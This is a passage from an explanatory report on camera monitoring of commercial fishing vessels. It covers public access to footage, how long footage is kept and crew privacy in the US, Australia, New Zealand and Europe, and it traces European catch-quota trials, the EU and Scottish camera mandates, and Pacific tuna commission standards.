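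Human observers took those photographs, so the ruling does not decide how a court would treat camera footage. But Congress put both kinds of image in the same definition, and anyone seeking camera images from the agency will probably cite the case. Other courts do not have to follow it, and it does not help anyone seeking video on a company's server.

Oceana brought a second case over Alaska, where trawlers in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands caught ten orcas in four months of 2023. Oceana's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) states that nine were dead and the tenth was seriously injured. NOAA had released images from that fishery, but blurred some so heavily that Oceana could not tell what animal they showed. ABC News' *Activists sue federal government for images of dead orcas*, citing the lawsuit, reports that NOAA said the Act required it to protect the identities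 of vessels and businesses.

In an older dispute, Patrick Paquette, a recreational angler from Massachusetts, spent a year trying to get video from on board herring trawlers and sued the agency under FOIA. After he obtained the video, it was used at a public management meeting in June 2009 as evidence of bycatch and of loopholes in the monitoring. Earthjustice's *Massachusetts Fisherman Wins Appeal for Herring Midwater Trawl Video* gives this account from the environmental lawyers' side.

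### How long the footage lasts

NOAA Fisheries used to keep raw footage permanently, as it did observers' paper records. Its *Electronic Monitoring Video Data that are Federal Records* (2020) explains that video files cost too much to keep forever and that the need for them declines after review. The National Archives, which must approve the destruction of federal records, approved a schedule for destroying the footage in May 2021. Under that schedule, set out in the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, NOAA Fisheries destroys raw footage five years after the end of the fishing year in which it was recorded.

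Companies that vessel owners hire have a shorter retention period, because the owners pay for the storage. *Third-Party Minimum Data Retention Period in Electronic Monitoring Programs* (Alger, 2020) recommends that they keep everything for at least 12 months after officials finish reconciling the year's catch figures. In August 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service (2025) told the companies that serve New England's groundfish boats that it had completed the 2024 fishing year on 1 July, and that they could not delete that year's footage until 2 July 2026. The companies therefore had to keep video of a trip that landed on 1 May 2024, the first day of that fishing year, for 26 months, and video of one that landed on the last day for 14 months. If the agency copied a haul from either trip, it would keep its own copy until the end of April 2030.

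Alger concedes that other fisheries programmes keep records longer and sometimes discover problems in that extra time. The agency accepted that it would lose some evidence, because making fishers store video for as long as paper would cost them too much. The directive applies only to programmes with permanent regulations, so trials can follow other rules. A programme may also require more than the minimum, and the Atlantic longline areas require two years. The agency had planned to review the policy in April 2025, and it still relied on the policy in letters that August.

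The agency keeps catch figures and compliance reports indefinitely, but scientists can no longer check them against the footage once it is deleted. If software for telling young bigeye from yellowfin improves greatly by 2032, nobody will be able to run it on the 2024 footage unless somebody saved it.

### Footage as evidence

A reviewer who sees a possible offence, such as a crew harassing a dolphin or an observer, can report it to the agency's law enforcement office. If a camera films an assault unrelated to fishing, NOAA Fisheries has little power to act itself, but it may refer the case to the Coast Guard if an exception to confidentiality allows it. The 2024 rule also lets federal agencies that combat illegal fishing or forced labour receive confidential information, though they may publish it only for enforcement.

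The cameras may help a mistreated deckhand as well as expose a dishonest skipper. But people who agreed to cameras to have their discards counted may not expect a border or labour investigator to see the video. The rule has procedures for federal employees who need the information for homeland and national security work. Otherwise, other agencies have to show that their use supports fisheries management, and staff may have to sign a promise not to disclose what they see.

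American fishers have had little success in arguing that monitoring breaches the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A Maine lobsterman challenged compulsory GPS tracking of his boat on this ground, but the lower courts dismissed the case and the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the American business radio programme Marketplace. A court might weigh a challenge to cameras differently, because they film the people on board rather than track the boat's position.

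### Australia: held by the regulator, usually for six months

In Australia the regulator, AFMA, holds the footage, and the country's freedom of information law covers it. If somebody asks for video, AFMA consults the fishers concerned before deciding whether to release it. It can refuse if releasing the footage would harm somebody's privacy or business, or if the footage is part of an investigation. For personal and business information, it must also consider the public interest.

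AFMA generally keeps footage for six months. Reviewers watch only about a tenth of the hauls on most tuna boats, so AFMA deletes most of that fleet's video unwatched. Quick deletion protects the crew from leaks, but it also means that investigators can rarely return to old hauls when a new suspicion arises. AFMA can keep clips longer for research or compliance. It had to do this in the Lakes Entrance shark case, because the fisher pleaded guilty about a year and a half after the incidents.

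Australian crews have some protection under the Privacy Act 1988. AFMA keeps cameras out of wheelhouses, sleeping quarters and break areas, gives only security-cleared staff access to the footage, and limits its use to fisheries management, including enforcement. It has also assessed the programme's effect on privacy. The vessel owner must tell the crew they are on camera.

### New Zealand: a bill to close the footage to the public

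The sharpest public dispute is in New Zealand, where the Ministry for Primary Industries holds the footage and people can request it under the Official Information Act 1982. In February 2025 the fisheries minister, Shane Jones, opened a consultation on two options. Under the first, the footage would stay under the Act, and the ministry would agree with the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about official secrecy, on how to treat requests. Under the second, Parliament would remove the footage from the Act. *Shane Jones doesn't want you to see footage from fishing boats*, published by The Spinoff, reported that he preferred the second.

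The government chose that option. Officials expected a "small reduction in transparency" and said the ministry would keep publishing other information about fishing (New Zealand Government, *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Fisheries Act 1996*). According to *The cameras were working*, a B2B News opinion piece that opposes the change, the bill was introduced on 18 March 2026 and about 220 boats had cameras by mid-2025. Under the *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), the ministry could still share footage in limited circumstances defined by law.

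Anyone who received footage from the ministry and passed it on could face a fine of up to NZ$50,000. RNZ's *Fisheries Minister Shane Jones overrode official advice for fines* (2026) reports that Jones chose this figure himself. The Ministry of Justice had advised a maximum of NZ$5,000 to NZ$10,000, in line with the Privacy Act, and had warned that the fine and the exemption could breach the Bill of Rights. The skipper who failed to report the dead Hector's dolphin paid NZ$5,000, a tenth of the proposed maximum for leaking the video of it. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets an actual fine against a maximum, and fishing companies can be fined far more. A court fined Westfleet Fishing nearly NZ$70,000 in 2023 for failing to weigh and report coral.

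Jones argued that the state was already filming men and women at work and should not give the footage to people who would use it as a weapon. He wanted only the state to enforce fishing law. Mark Ngata of Moana New Zealand, the country's largest Māori-owned seafood company, made a more moderate case. In RNZ's *Olympian Blair Tuke calls on government to scrap Fisheries legislation* (2026), he said that the company used cameras eight years before they became compulsory and that review by the ministry was enough. He opposed public release but would consider an independent officer of Parliament as a reviewer.

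The Chief Ombudsman, John Allen, replied that the law already lets officials withhold footage for good reasons. He told the committee examining the bill that the exemption was excessive and could lower trust in the industry and the government, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Chief Ombudsman says fishing boat camera footage should not be excluded*. The disagreement is over whether deciding each request separately protects crews well enough. The bill would give crews near certainty, which the existing law does not, that officials would refuse a request. But a person with a good reason to see one clip, such as a seabird scientist, could see it only if the ministry decided that the request fit one of the permitted circumstances.

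Campaigners also cited the cameras' results. In the Otago Daily Times' *Bill slammed as 'beginning of the end for our fish stocks'*, Sam Woolford of the recreational fishing group LegaSea says that reported discards rose by about 46 per cent when cameras arrived. If the figure is right, it is good evidence for cameras but not for public access, because officials would still review the video under the bill. Public access lets outsiders check the officials. The ministry decides which footage to review and whom to prosecute, and if it ignored offences on the video, nobody outside could find out. Ngata's independent reviewer might meet that concern without publishing footage of crews online.

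On 18 June 2026 the select committee learned that the bill would not go further before the general election. Tukaki (2026), in *Fisheries Bill Dead in the Water Stalls as Public Backlash Forces Retreat*, attributes the delay to public opposition. Greenpeace, which opposed the bill, quotes its campaigner in *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) as saying that it could still return. By October, according to Waiheke Gulf News' *Bottom trawling rises to the surface*, National and Act, two of the parties in the government, no longer supported the bill. MacManus (2026), in *Why fisheries policy is such a hot issue this election*, found both campaigning on policies to protect fish. As the election approached, the footage therefore remained under the OIA, and officials could still withhold it case by case.

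### What each side would lose

Crews have a strong claim to privacy, because few other workers have to accept a government camera over their workplace for a whole shift. They also live on the boat for days or weeks, even if the cameras cover only the working deck. A short clip can show a deckhand struggling with a dying shark without showing that he had no safe way to release it, and viewers may mistake a lawful discard for a crime.

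Owners worry more about trade secrets. The footage and its position data show when, where and with what gear a skipper found fish. One skipper in Britain admitted switching off his tracking system to hide his fishing grounds. This information loses value with time, so an authority could protect much of that value by delaying release for a year or two. A delay does little to protect the privacy of a deckhand whose face is on the video.

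The argument for public access is that the fish and the protected animals belong to the public, and crews catch them under a public licence. The Association for Professional Observers argues in *Public Access to Observer Data* that without access, independent scientists cannot judge whether monitoring works or whether managers are right about overfishing. Summaries are a poor substitute when they hide too much. American officials have merged figures from areas where too few boats fished, so that each published figure covers at least three vessels. The association feared that a 2012 proposal, since withdrawn, would count companies instead of vessels. If two companies had 15 boats each in one area, the figures for all 30 would then be merged into those of a larger area, hiding any local harm.

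Regulators have a practical reason to promise secrecy. On the West Coast and in New England, owners choose cameras as an alternative to human monitors, and those who expect the footage to be made public can choose a human monitor instead. NZ Herald quotes Jones promising that fishers would not need to worry about the release of private or commercially sensitive footage. New Zealand's cameras are compulsory, but he still needed fishers' cooperation because only the crew can clean the lenses and handle the catch in view. Regulators don't need to promise complete secrecy, though. Firm rules against releasing faces and recent fishing positions would remove much of the fear while still allowing people to request images of dead animals.

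### European law gives rights to the people in the picture

American and New Zealand law mostly weighs the public's right to know against the interests of the fishing business. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, focuses instead on the rights of individuals. Under the GDPR, any video in which somebody could recognise a deckhand contains that person's personal data, even if the camera is there to film fish. Britain kept a similar law after leaving the EU.

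Whoever holds the footage needs a legal basis for using the personal data in it. Consent is a weak basis because it must be freely given, and a deckhand whose employer has accepted cameras can hardly refuse them and keep the job. The GDPR also discourages public authorities from relying on consent where they have much more power than the person concerned. A compulsory programme can more safely rely on a legal duty or a public task defined in legislation.

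The holder must also tell the crew why it is filming, collect no more than it needs for that purpose, and delete the footage when the purpose ends. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so an authority that keeps video for five years has to justify keeping it that long. It can't freely reuse footage that it collected to check discards for an unrelated purpose, such as settling a dispute about working hours. Deckhands may ask for a copy of the video they appear in, though the holder has to protect the other people in it. A separate EU directive on police data applies to criminal investigations.

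These duties favour systems that record as little of the crew as possible. The Dutch CatchWAM box films only the end of the conveyor belt, so its images raise few privacy problems, although a discard record linked to a named skipper may still be personal data. But a camera that never films the crew cannot show someone throwing a fish overboard elsewhere on the deck.

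## Europe's move from volunteer trials to a legal duty

European authorities began with voluntary schemes that rewarded boat owners for accepting cameras. From 2008, owners in Denmark, Scotland and several other places could catch more cod than the normal quota allowed if their boats carried cameras and counted every cod they caught against their quota, including any the crew threw back. This arrangement, known as catch quota management, lasted for most of a decade. When governments later made cameras compulsory, they mostly started with other fleets.

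### Extra cod for counting every cod

*Discarding of cod in the Danish Fully Documented Fisheries trials* (Ulrich, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) describes a vicious circle that low catch limits for cod had started by about 2000. Boats that had used up their quota kept catching cod, and crews threw the surplus back or sold it on the black market. Scientists then had poor figures for how many cod had died, and advised even lower limits for the next year. In 2008 Denmark's fisheries minister proposed to the other EU governments that quotas should cover everything a boat caught, not only what it landed.

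From 2010, the EU allowed member states to let boats with cameras catch additional cod, up to 5 per cent of the national quota at first and 12 per cent from 2011. No boat could exceed its normal limit by more than 30 per cent, and cod below the minimum landing size counted as part of the catch.

Denmark set each boat's premium at 75 per cent of its estimated discards, based on the share of the catch that the whole fishery had discarded the year before. If a boat could land 100 tonnes and the fishery had discarded a fifth of its catch, the boat would be estimated to catch 125 tonnes and discard 25, so its premium would be about 19 tonnes. Its quota would rise to 119 tonnes, but every cod it caught would count against that quota. A crew that still discarded a fifth would land only 95 tonnes, while one that cut discards to a twentieth would land 113. The owner would gain only if discards fell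 below about 16 per cent of the catch.

### The Danish trial

Six boats joined the first Danish trial in September 2008, when the incentive was a doubled cod quota. When a smaller premium replaced it in 2010, only two of the six stayed, and five new trawlers joined them. DTU Aqua's *Danish catch quota management trials* (2012) reports that 22 boats took part in 2011 and that they also got exceptions from the limits on days at sea. Ulrich and colleagues report that most of the boats that joined after 2010 stayed. The smaller premium seems to have disappointed owners used to a doubled quota but still attracted those who had never had one.

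Danish crews could still discard undersized cod, but they had to put them in standard baskets and hold each basket up to a camera for a few seconds. Reviewers at the fisheries agency watched about a tenth of each boat's hauls and counted the baskets, taking a full one as 22 to 25 kilograms. They always included one of the last five hauls of a trip, when they most suspected crews of highgrading, or throwing back small marketable fish to save quota for larger, more valuable ones.

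Since 2011 every EU boat had been supposed to log discards above 50 kilograms, but authorities largely did not enforce the rule. The boats with cameras in the trial made up 90 to 100 per cent of the vessels that reported any discarded cod, and accounted for nearly all of the reported weight. In half of the 4,105 hauls for which Ulrich and colleagues had both a skipper's and a reviewer's figure, the two differed by five kilograms or less.

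This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because skippers and reviewers both estimated weight from the same baskets. On trips that carried a scientific observer, the skippers' figures for discarded cod were about half the observer's. The table compares the estimates for trawlers.

| Cod discarded, as a share of the catch | Camera boats, from logbooks | Camera boats, from observers | Boats without cameras, from observers |
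|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea, 2012 | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| North Sea, 2013 | 1% | 7% | 22% |
| Skagerrak, 2012 | 3% | 8% | 54% |
| Skagerrak, 2013 | 2% | 12% | 39% |

Even by the observers' figures, boats with cameras discarded far less. Some of the estimates are weak, as the Skagerrak figure for camera boats is based on one observed trip a year. The volunteers also differed from the rest of the fleet, since many were targeting cod. Comparing the same boats before and after they joined avoids this problem, and it also suggests that they discarded less with cameras. After joining, many of them landed a larger share of small cod. The landings of other boats with the same gear showed no comparable shift, and scientists had seen no unusually large generation of young cod. Most likely, crews had previously thrown the small fish back.

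Two boats under-reported large quantities of discards for about three months around the end of the 2010 quota year. The agency noticed the mismatch, increased its checks on both boats and deducted from their quotas the cod its reviewers had seen. Ulrich and colleagues write that a phone call was enough to restore honest reporting.

### The Scottish scheme

Scotland also started in 2008, with seven boats. Each received two fishing trips a year that did not count against its quota or its days at sea, and in return could not discard any North Sea cod. In 2010 the government replaced this with a scheme for 20 boats that offered up to 30 per cent more cod quota, more days at sea and permission to fish in areas temporarily closed to others. Needle, Dinsdale and colleagues (2015), in *Scottish science applications of Remote Electronic Monitoring*, describe how owners bid for places by naming the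 extra quota they would need. Officials accepted the lowest bids first until the national allowance ran out, which let them put cameras on more boats.

The scheme always had more applicants than places. Marine Scotland's *Report on Catch Quota Management using Remote Electronic Monitoring (REM)* (2011) records that 25 of the 26 boats invited that year accepted. Participating boats had to stop fishing when their cod quota ran out unless their owners could lease more. Most were large, successful trawlers whose owners could afford to.

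By September 2014, 46 boats had taken part and 27 were still members. Twelve had left for unknown reasons, one had been sold and another had sunk. Officials had expelled three for refusing to record discards and two for other breaches. That is about one boat in nine, even though all had volunteered and stood to lose a valuable benefit.

Needle and colleagues, at the Scottish government's marine laboratory, wanted to use the footage for science as well as enforcement. They sampled a fifth of the trips and a fifth of the hauls on those trips, or about 4 per cent of all hauls, and looked for only six species. Analysts could not concentrate for more than about an hour at a time. When the laboratory tried to identify every fish and invertebrate that a trawler discarded on a one-week trip, it took three months, according to van Helmond and colleagues (2020), who reviewed camera trials in Europe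 and elsewhere. This workload led to the development of CatchMonitor, the software for counting discards.

England ran a similar scheme that also banned discarding North Sea cod. The Marine Management Organisation's *Catch Quota Trials* estimates that participating boats discarded 0.03 per cent of their cod in 2013.

### When the extra quota ended

In December 2014 the EU and Norway, which manage North Sea cod together, agreed that 2015 would be the last year of the additional quota. The Danish trial ended in 2016. Van Helmond and colleagues list 2015 as the final year of the Dutch cod trial, which had 12 boats, and 2016 as the final year of the German trial, which had two. They listed the Scottish trial as still running. In England, the UK government (2020) was still offering boats that carried cameras extra quota for cod and five other species that year. But Van Helmond (2021) told the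 European Parliament's fisheries committee that none of the European trials had developed into a full programme.

Rewarding boats with extra quota could never have covered the whole fleet. If every boat received the maximum 30 per cent extra, a national allowance of 12 per cent would run out once boats holding 40 per cent of the quota had joined. Denmark reached about that point: its camera boats made up 6 to 9 per cent of the vessels landing North Sea cod but landed about 40 per cent of it, and by 2014 the trial had closed to new entrants. The boats outside the trial, which discarded the most, had no reason to change.

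The premium also became hard to justify. It had compensated owners for counting fish that their competitors could throw back without using quota, but then the EU required every boat to count those fish.

The trials showed that the camera equipment worked on commercial trawlers and that owners would carry it in return for enough extra quota. They could not show how many would keep it without extra quota, and the best evidence on that is discouraging, because four of the first six Danish boats left when the extra quota was only reduced. Organisers of a trial that depends on an incentive need to decide, before the incentive ends, what will replace it. The EU replaced extra quota with a ban on discarding, which it agreed in 2013, but it did not agree on compulsory cameras until 2023.

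### A ban that nobody could see crews break

The EU's ban on discarding fish, known as the landing obligation, came with the 2013 reform of its common fisheries policy. It requires crews to bring ashore the fish they catch of species under quota. It began in 2015 with boats that fish for pelagic species such as herring and mackerel. Boats fishing near the seabed followed in stages from 2016 to 2019.

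A crew that obeys the discard ban fills part of the hold with fish that sell for little, and those fish use up quota that could have gone to more valuable ones. If the crew throws them overboard instead, inspectors at the dock find no evidence of it. Inspectors can also board boats at sea, but they see only what happens while they are there.

The ban also made logbooks less useful as evidence. A skipper who logged a discard under the Danish scheme lost some quota, but one who logs an illegal discard confesses to an offence. Poor logging was to be expected, because hardly any boats without cameras had complied with the unenforced rule on logging discards. Needle and colleagues warned that making discarding a crime must not damage the figures that scientists use to assess fish stocks. They suggested that cameras might be a better way to monitor the ban than observers.

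Denmark moved first, deciding in 2020 to put cameras on trawlers fishing for langoustine in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. Twelve boats volunteered for the initial phase, and the final phase covered 73. FiskerForum (2023), a trade publication, calls the introduction controversial but reports that an evaluation found the cameras effective for documenting catches and enforcing the ban. Crews recorded more cod, hake and haddock in 2022 and 2023. More fish in the sea could explain some of the rise, but the cameras may also have led crews to report more fully, since Australian skippers logged more discards after cameras became compulsory there.

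### Opposition and the EU compromise

Fishers elsewhere in Europe resisted cameras. Eurofish's *Electronic monitoring could be a potent tool* reports that they saw them as an invasion of a private workspace and a sign of official mistrust, and that managers were reluctant to use a tool they knew was unpopular. Managers also held back because each member state polices its own fleet, so a government that acted alone would put its boats at a disadvantage against those of neighbouring countries, which could still discard fish unseen.

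An EU-wide rule removes that disadvantage, but the member states and the European Parliament had to agree on it. The European Commission proposed a revision of the control rules in 2018. According to the European Parliament's *Revision of the fisheries control system*, the Parliament's fisheries committee would accept only voluntary cameras, but the full Parliament overruled it and voted to require them on a minimum percentage of boats over 12 metres with a high risk of breaking the landing obligation.

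The final law, Regulation (EU) 2023/2842, dates from November 2023 and came into force on 9 January 2024. According to FiskerForum, it requires boats of 18 metres or more that may pose a high risk of non-compliance with the landing obligation to carry electronic monitoring systems, including cameras. Unlike the Parliament's version, it leaves out boats between 12 and 18 metres, but it covers every larger boat in the high-risk group instead of a percentage. The regulation applies in stages, the last on 10 January 2028 (EU Monitor, 2023), when the camera duty is due to start.

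The duty's effect will depend on which boats authorities judge to be high risk, and this is hard to judge well. They need evidence of discarding, and boats without cameras produce very little. If Danish officials had ranked boats by the discards in their logbooks, the volunteers with cameras would have looked like the worst offenders and the other boats almost blameless. The type of gear, the mix of species in an area, and observers' figures for similar boats are better signs of risk. A fleet that lands hardly any undersized fish, although observers regularly see them in its nets, also deserves suspicion.

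In late 2026, a little over a year before the first boats must carry cameras, the other parts of the regulation are further along. Agence Europe's *European Commission ratifies new control rules* describes detailed rules on satellite tracking and electronic catch reporting that were to apply from 10 January 2026. Allen reports that electronic reporting is already compulsory for most vessels and that tracking will extend to smaller boats by 2028. For cameras, governments still need to know which boats count as high risk, and each will need people to review the footage. OptiFish, an EU project testing software that could speed up the review, is due to run until 2028, so its final results may come after the first boats have to start recording.

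### Scotland's own rules

The EU regulation does not bind British boats, and Scotland has acted sooner. It again began with an incentive, this time permission to use certain fishing gear. The Scottish Government's *Remote Electronic Monitoring (REM)* describes a 2017 order under which about 20 scallop boats paid for their own camera systems so that they could tow ten dredges (heavy metal frames that scrape shellfish off the seabed) on each side between six and 12 nautical miles from shore. The government did not have to give up any quota, and the permission did not expire with a yearly quota agreement.

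Regulations in 2024 then made cameras compulsory. Ministers laid a first version before the Scottish Parliament in March of that year, then withdrew it and replaced it a month later. The duty began for scallop boats on 17 June 2024, according to the Scottish Government's *Scallop fishing*. It has applied to pelagic boats since 7 March 2026. The Fishing Daily's *REM Requirements Now in Force For Pelagic Fishing Trips* (2026) reports that it covers certain types of pelagic boat at least 12 metres long. Both duties apply to foreign boats in Scottish waters and to Scottish boats wherever they fish, according to the Scottish Parliament. Some trawlers from EU countries therefore need cameras in Scottish waters almost two years before EU law could require them.

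The trawlers that catch cod, haddock and other fish near the seabed have no such duty, although boats from that fleet carried cameras under the quota scheme for years. The Fishing Daily's *Equivalent of 18 million fish suppers dumped in sea each year* reports that campaign groups and a federation of creel fishers, who catch shellfish in baited traps, have written to the Scottish government to object that the trawlers are still allowed to report their own bycatch. They want the same rules for all competitors.

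### England's single volunteer

Defra, the government department responsible for fishing in English waters, also started with volunteers, but it announced that it planned to impose requirements later. Its *Proposals for expanding the use of remote electronic monitoring in English waters* set out a move from pilots to whole fisheries. In May 2024 Defra confirmed the plan, beginning with an "early adopter" phase in which officials would learn how each fishery worked before setting its requirements.

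The first volunteer was the Frank Bonefaas, a 118-metre freezer trawler that catches, freezes and packs mackerel, herring and blue whiting. She is the largest vessel in the British fleet, and fitting the equipment took 18 days between June and August 2024, according to the Marine Science blog's *Fish, Camera, Action* (2024). The team wanted to check the catch records, confirm that the crew kept the whole catch, estimate unwanted catches, count interactions with sensitive species and find ways to improve the biological data.

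The trial ended after nearly 18 months of recording. In the Marine Science blog's *And that's a wrap* (2026), Phil Haslam, managing director of the company that operates the vessel, says that "fitting cameras is the easy bit" and that the focus should now be on analysing the data and getting value from them. The Scottish laboratory's three months of work on one trip supports his point. The government's scientists were still analysing the English footage after the trial ended. Their account describes new insights into the fishery but does not give discard figures or report how well the footage matched the catch records.

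In November 2026 Defra announced that large pelagic vessels in English waters must carry cameras, sensors and satellite positioning from November 2028, subject to parliamentary timings. Defra's *New cameras and sensors to help protect fish stocks & marine life* calls the trial successful and says its lessons shaped the policy. The trial had one volunteer and no published accuracy figures, so it is better evidence that the equipment can work on a factory ship than that officials can use it to measure a fleet's discards. The fisheries minister, Stephen Morgan, said that the government would be able to "fully monitor" fishing at sea for the first time. The recording will be complete, but Defra has not said how much of the footage anyone will watch.

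Many of the boats already have cameras, which Defra attributes to a wider shift in the industry towards transparency. Scotland's law is probably part of the reason, since trawlers that follow mackerel through Scottish waters have needed cameras since March 2026. Haslam said he valued the English trial because it let his company answer critics of its fishing and helped it prepare for the Scottish requirement. He did not give extra quota as a reason. One company's experience is not enough to show how other owners would respond, but a known deadline gives them a reason to volunteer early that remains after a quota premium ends.

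## Pacific tuna fleets and the problem of several authorities

Scotland can require cameras on any foreign trawler in its waters because one government makes the rules there and can prosecute a skipper who breaks them. No government has that much control over a Pacific tuna longliner's whole trip. A company in one country may own the vessel, register it in a second, buy a licence to fish in the waters of a third, and send it on to the high seas, which no country governs. The crew may land the catch in a fourth country or transfer it at sea to a cargo ship from a fifth.

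| Authority | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag state, which registers the vessel | Require cameras, review footage and prosecute, wherever the vessel fishes | Strict rules burden its own fleet |
| Coastal state, in whose waters the vessel fishes | Make cameras a condition of the licence and punish offences in those waters | It cannot prosecute for what happens on the high seas |
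| Port state, where the vessel unloads | Inspect the vessel and its catch | The vessel may unload at sea |
| Owner's country | Investigate its own companies and citizens | It does not control the vessel |
| Regional tuna commission | Adopt rules that its members must apply | It has no courts or patrol boats |

Suppose a longliner fishes both in an island state's waters and on the high seas during one trip. If the footage shows the crew finning sharks in the island state's waters, the island state can prosecute. If the finning happened on the high seas, the island state has to send the evidence to the flag state and ask it to act. The treaty that set up the regional commission requires the flag state to investigate, but the flag state decides whether to prosecute.

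### Coverage on purse seiners and longliners

The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) has 26 members and manages the world's largest tuna fishery. Its rules require observers on all purse seine trips in the tropics but on only 5 per cent of longline fishing, according to SeafoodSource's *WCPFC establishes electronic monitoring, crew labor standards but fails again on transshipment*.

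Purse seiners are easier to monitor than longliners because they catch much of their tuna in the waters of island states, which can refuse a licence to a vessel without an observer. They also usually unload in port, where an observer can join or leave. Longliners may work on the high seas for months. A review for the commission, Project 93, concluded that cameras would add little on purse seiners but could fill several gaps in the monitoring of longliners, such as checking catches against limits and recording discards.

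In the eastern Pacific, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) also requires observers on 5 per cent of fishing by longliners over 20 metres. The Global Tuna Alliance, a group of retailers and supply companies, says that large purse seiners there have full observer coverage and small ones have almost none. The data that longline observers collect do not always reach the IATTC. A proposal from Ecuador, which the IATTC circulated in 2026, quotes an earlier recommendation that members submit all their longline observer data since 2013 or explain why any are missing.

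At 5 per cent coverage, observers can easily miss rare animals. In a fleet where 10 hauls in 1,000 catch a turtle, there is a 60 per cent chance that observers see none of those hauls, compared with about 11 per cent at 20 per cent coverage. The WCPFC's scientific committee said in 2026 that coverage of at least 10 per cent would give reasonably good estimates for species that longliners catch often, but that turtles and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) would need more.

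### What happened after the trials

The trials in the Solomon Islands, Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia depended heavily on outside money. It is unclear whether the boats kept their cameras when the trials ended.

An international project led by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization paid for Fiji's earlier pilot, in which analysts reviewed fewer than half of the trips. In July 2026 the fisheries ministry announced that it had completed the first phase of a new programme, paid for entirely from the 2025–26 national budget. According to FBC News' *Fiji boosts offshore fisheries monitoring* (2026), the ministry had installed cameras on selected vessels, set up its own servers and trained analysts, who were already reviewing footage. The ministry's need to do all this again suggests that little of the pilot's system had survived.

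The government allocated a further $515,000, presumably Fijian dollars, for the next financial year. That is roughly US$230,000 at about 45 US cents to the Fijian dollar. At the average prices Sylvia and colleagues found elsewhere, it would equip about 17 boats and leave nothing for reviewing footage. Fiji could equip more boats if it reuses equipment or owners pay part of the cost, but covering the 90 longliners in its earlier plan will probably take several more budgets.

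Still, national funding has an advantage over a grant because the ministry's analysts do not lose their jobs when a foreign project closes, and the ministry can plan for the footage before it buys more cameras. Fiji also largely avoids divided authority over boats that carry its own flag and land in its ports. A neighbour that licenses mostly foreign boats would find this programme harder to copy.

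Funding is uncertain in richer countries too. In June 2025 the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025), which advises the US government on fisheries around Hawaii and the American Pacific territories, recommended phasing in cameras on longliners from 2025 to 2027. Budget cuts were reducing the number of observers. The National Marine Fisheries Service had secured money for installation, administration and sampling through 2027 but had not committed to paying after that. The council wanted to select vessels for early installation at random rather than take volunteers, so that scientists could compare boats with and without cameras during the changeover.

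Trials in the eastern Pacific are smaller. An IATTC working group report describes one 22-metre longliner that had carried three cameras as well as observers for four months. In Ecuador, the industrial longline fleet was leading its own pilot with the equipment company Zunibal and the conservation group WWF. A fleet that pays for a pilot may be more likely to keep the cameras, but it also has an interest in what the resulting standards require.

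### What the two commissions agreed

A vessel may fish under several countries' rules on one trip, so those countries need to agree on what counts as a valid record. If one country's reviewers list every shark and another's list only the tuna, nobody can combine their data. Regional standards are meant to prevent this.

The WCPFC agreed in 2019 that cameras should be used to verify catch data and check compliance with its rules, the same purposes as its observer programme. It adopted interim standards in December 2024, after more than ten years of negotiation, and was the last of the tuna commissions to do so. The standards cover equipment, including camera angles, and the data that reviewers must extract. They also include a template for the vessel monitoring plan. The Pew Charitable Trusts told RNZ (2024) that the standards made it possible to include camera data in the commission's records.

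The standards did not require any vessel to carry a camera. A year later the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, which works with tuna companies and campaigns for better monitoring, complained that the commission had again failed to raise the 5 per cent requirement and that work to implement the standards had not advanced.

The December 2025 meeting did, however, create an incentive by letting some tropical tuna longline fleets catch more bigeye if they accept more monitoring, which can be done with cameras. Denmark and Scotland had made a similar offer to cod fishers, but Pacific fleets can also meet the condition with observers, so an owner will choose cameras only if they are cheaper or more convenient.

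The eastern commission adopted standards sooner but is more cautious about replacing observers. ISSF's *Minimum standards for electronic monitoring is top win* (2024) reports that members adopted interim standards in September 2024. According to the text published by IATTC, members will review the resolution in 2027 and discuss whether cameras could replace some observers. In 2026 the commission kept the minimum of 5 per cent human coverage and let cameras supplement it. According to ISSF, staff will assess the camera data in 2027, and members will reconsider the human minimum in 2029.

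The United States took a different position in each commission. In the east, its 2026 proposal, published by IATTC, kept the human minimum and encouraged members to submit camera data as well. In the west, it proposed letting members meet the whole requirement with cameras. If the western proposal passed, a fleet with cameras on every longliner and no observers could comply in the west and break the rules in the east.

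### The American proposal for the western Pacific

The United States was chosen to draft a camera programme at the December 2025 meeting, according to Saving Seafood (2025). The revised draft, which WCPFC (2026) circulated in August 2026, would raise monitoring of longliners to 10 per cent by 1 January 2028 and 20 per cent by 1 January 2029. It covers vessels that fish on the high seas or in the waters of two or more countries. Members could use cameras or observers to meet the new minimum, which would replace the 5 per cent rule for these vessels.

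The draft defines camera coverage as the share of fishing that reviewers analyse, which it calculates as

camera coverage = share of vessels with cameras × share of their fishing that reviewers analyse

A member can reach 20 per cent in different ways. Suppose it has 100 longliners that each make 200 hauls a year, or 20,000 hauls in all.

| Boats with cameras | Share of their hauls reviewed | Hauls reviewed | Coverage | Boats without cameras |
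|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4,000 | 20% | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 4,000 | 20% | 60 |
| 20 | 100% | 4,000 | 20% | 80 |

For the same amount of review work, putting cameras on all 100 boats in a fleet means any skipper might have a haul reviewed, whereas if only 20 boats have cameras, the other skippers know that nobody will check their logbooks against video. The first version of the American proposal would have required cameras on every high-seas longliner. The August version dropped this requirement, which probably made the proposal easier to accept but also removed much of skippers' reason to report honestly. It requires members to spread coverage across the fleet so that the data are representative. That would improve the catch estimates if members chose the boats fairly, but crews on the chosen boats may still fish or report differently from the rest.

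The formula also doesn't account for hauls that the cameras fail to record. If the cameras on 40 boats capture 90 per cent of their hauls and reviewers watch half of that video, they have reviewed 18 per cent of the fleet's fishing. A member that counted only the recorded hauls could still report 20 per cent. To guard against this, the draft calls for members to report separately how much fishing the cameras recorded and how much reviewers watched, and to explain how they calculated the figures.

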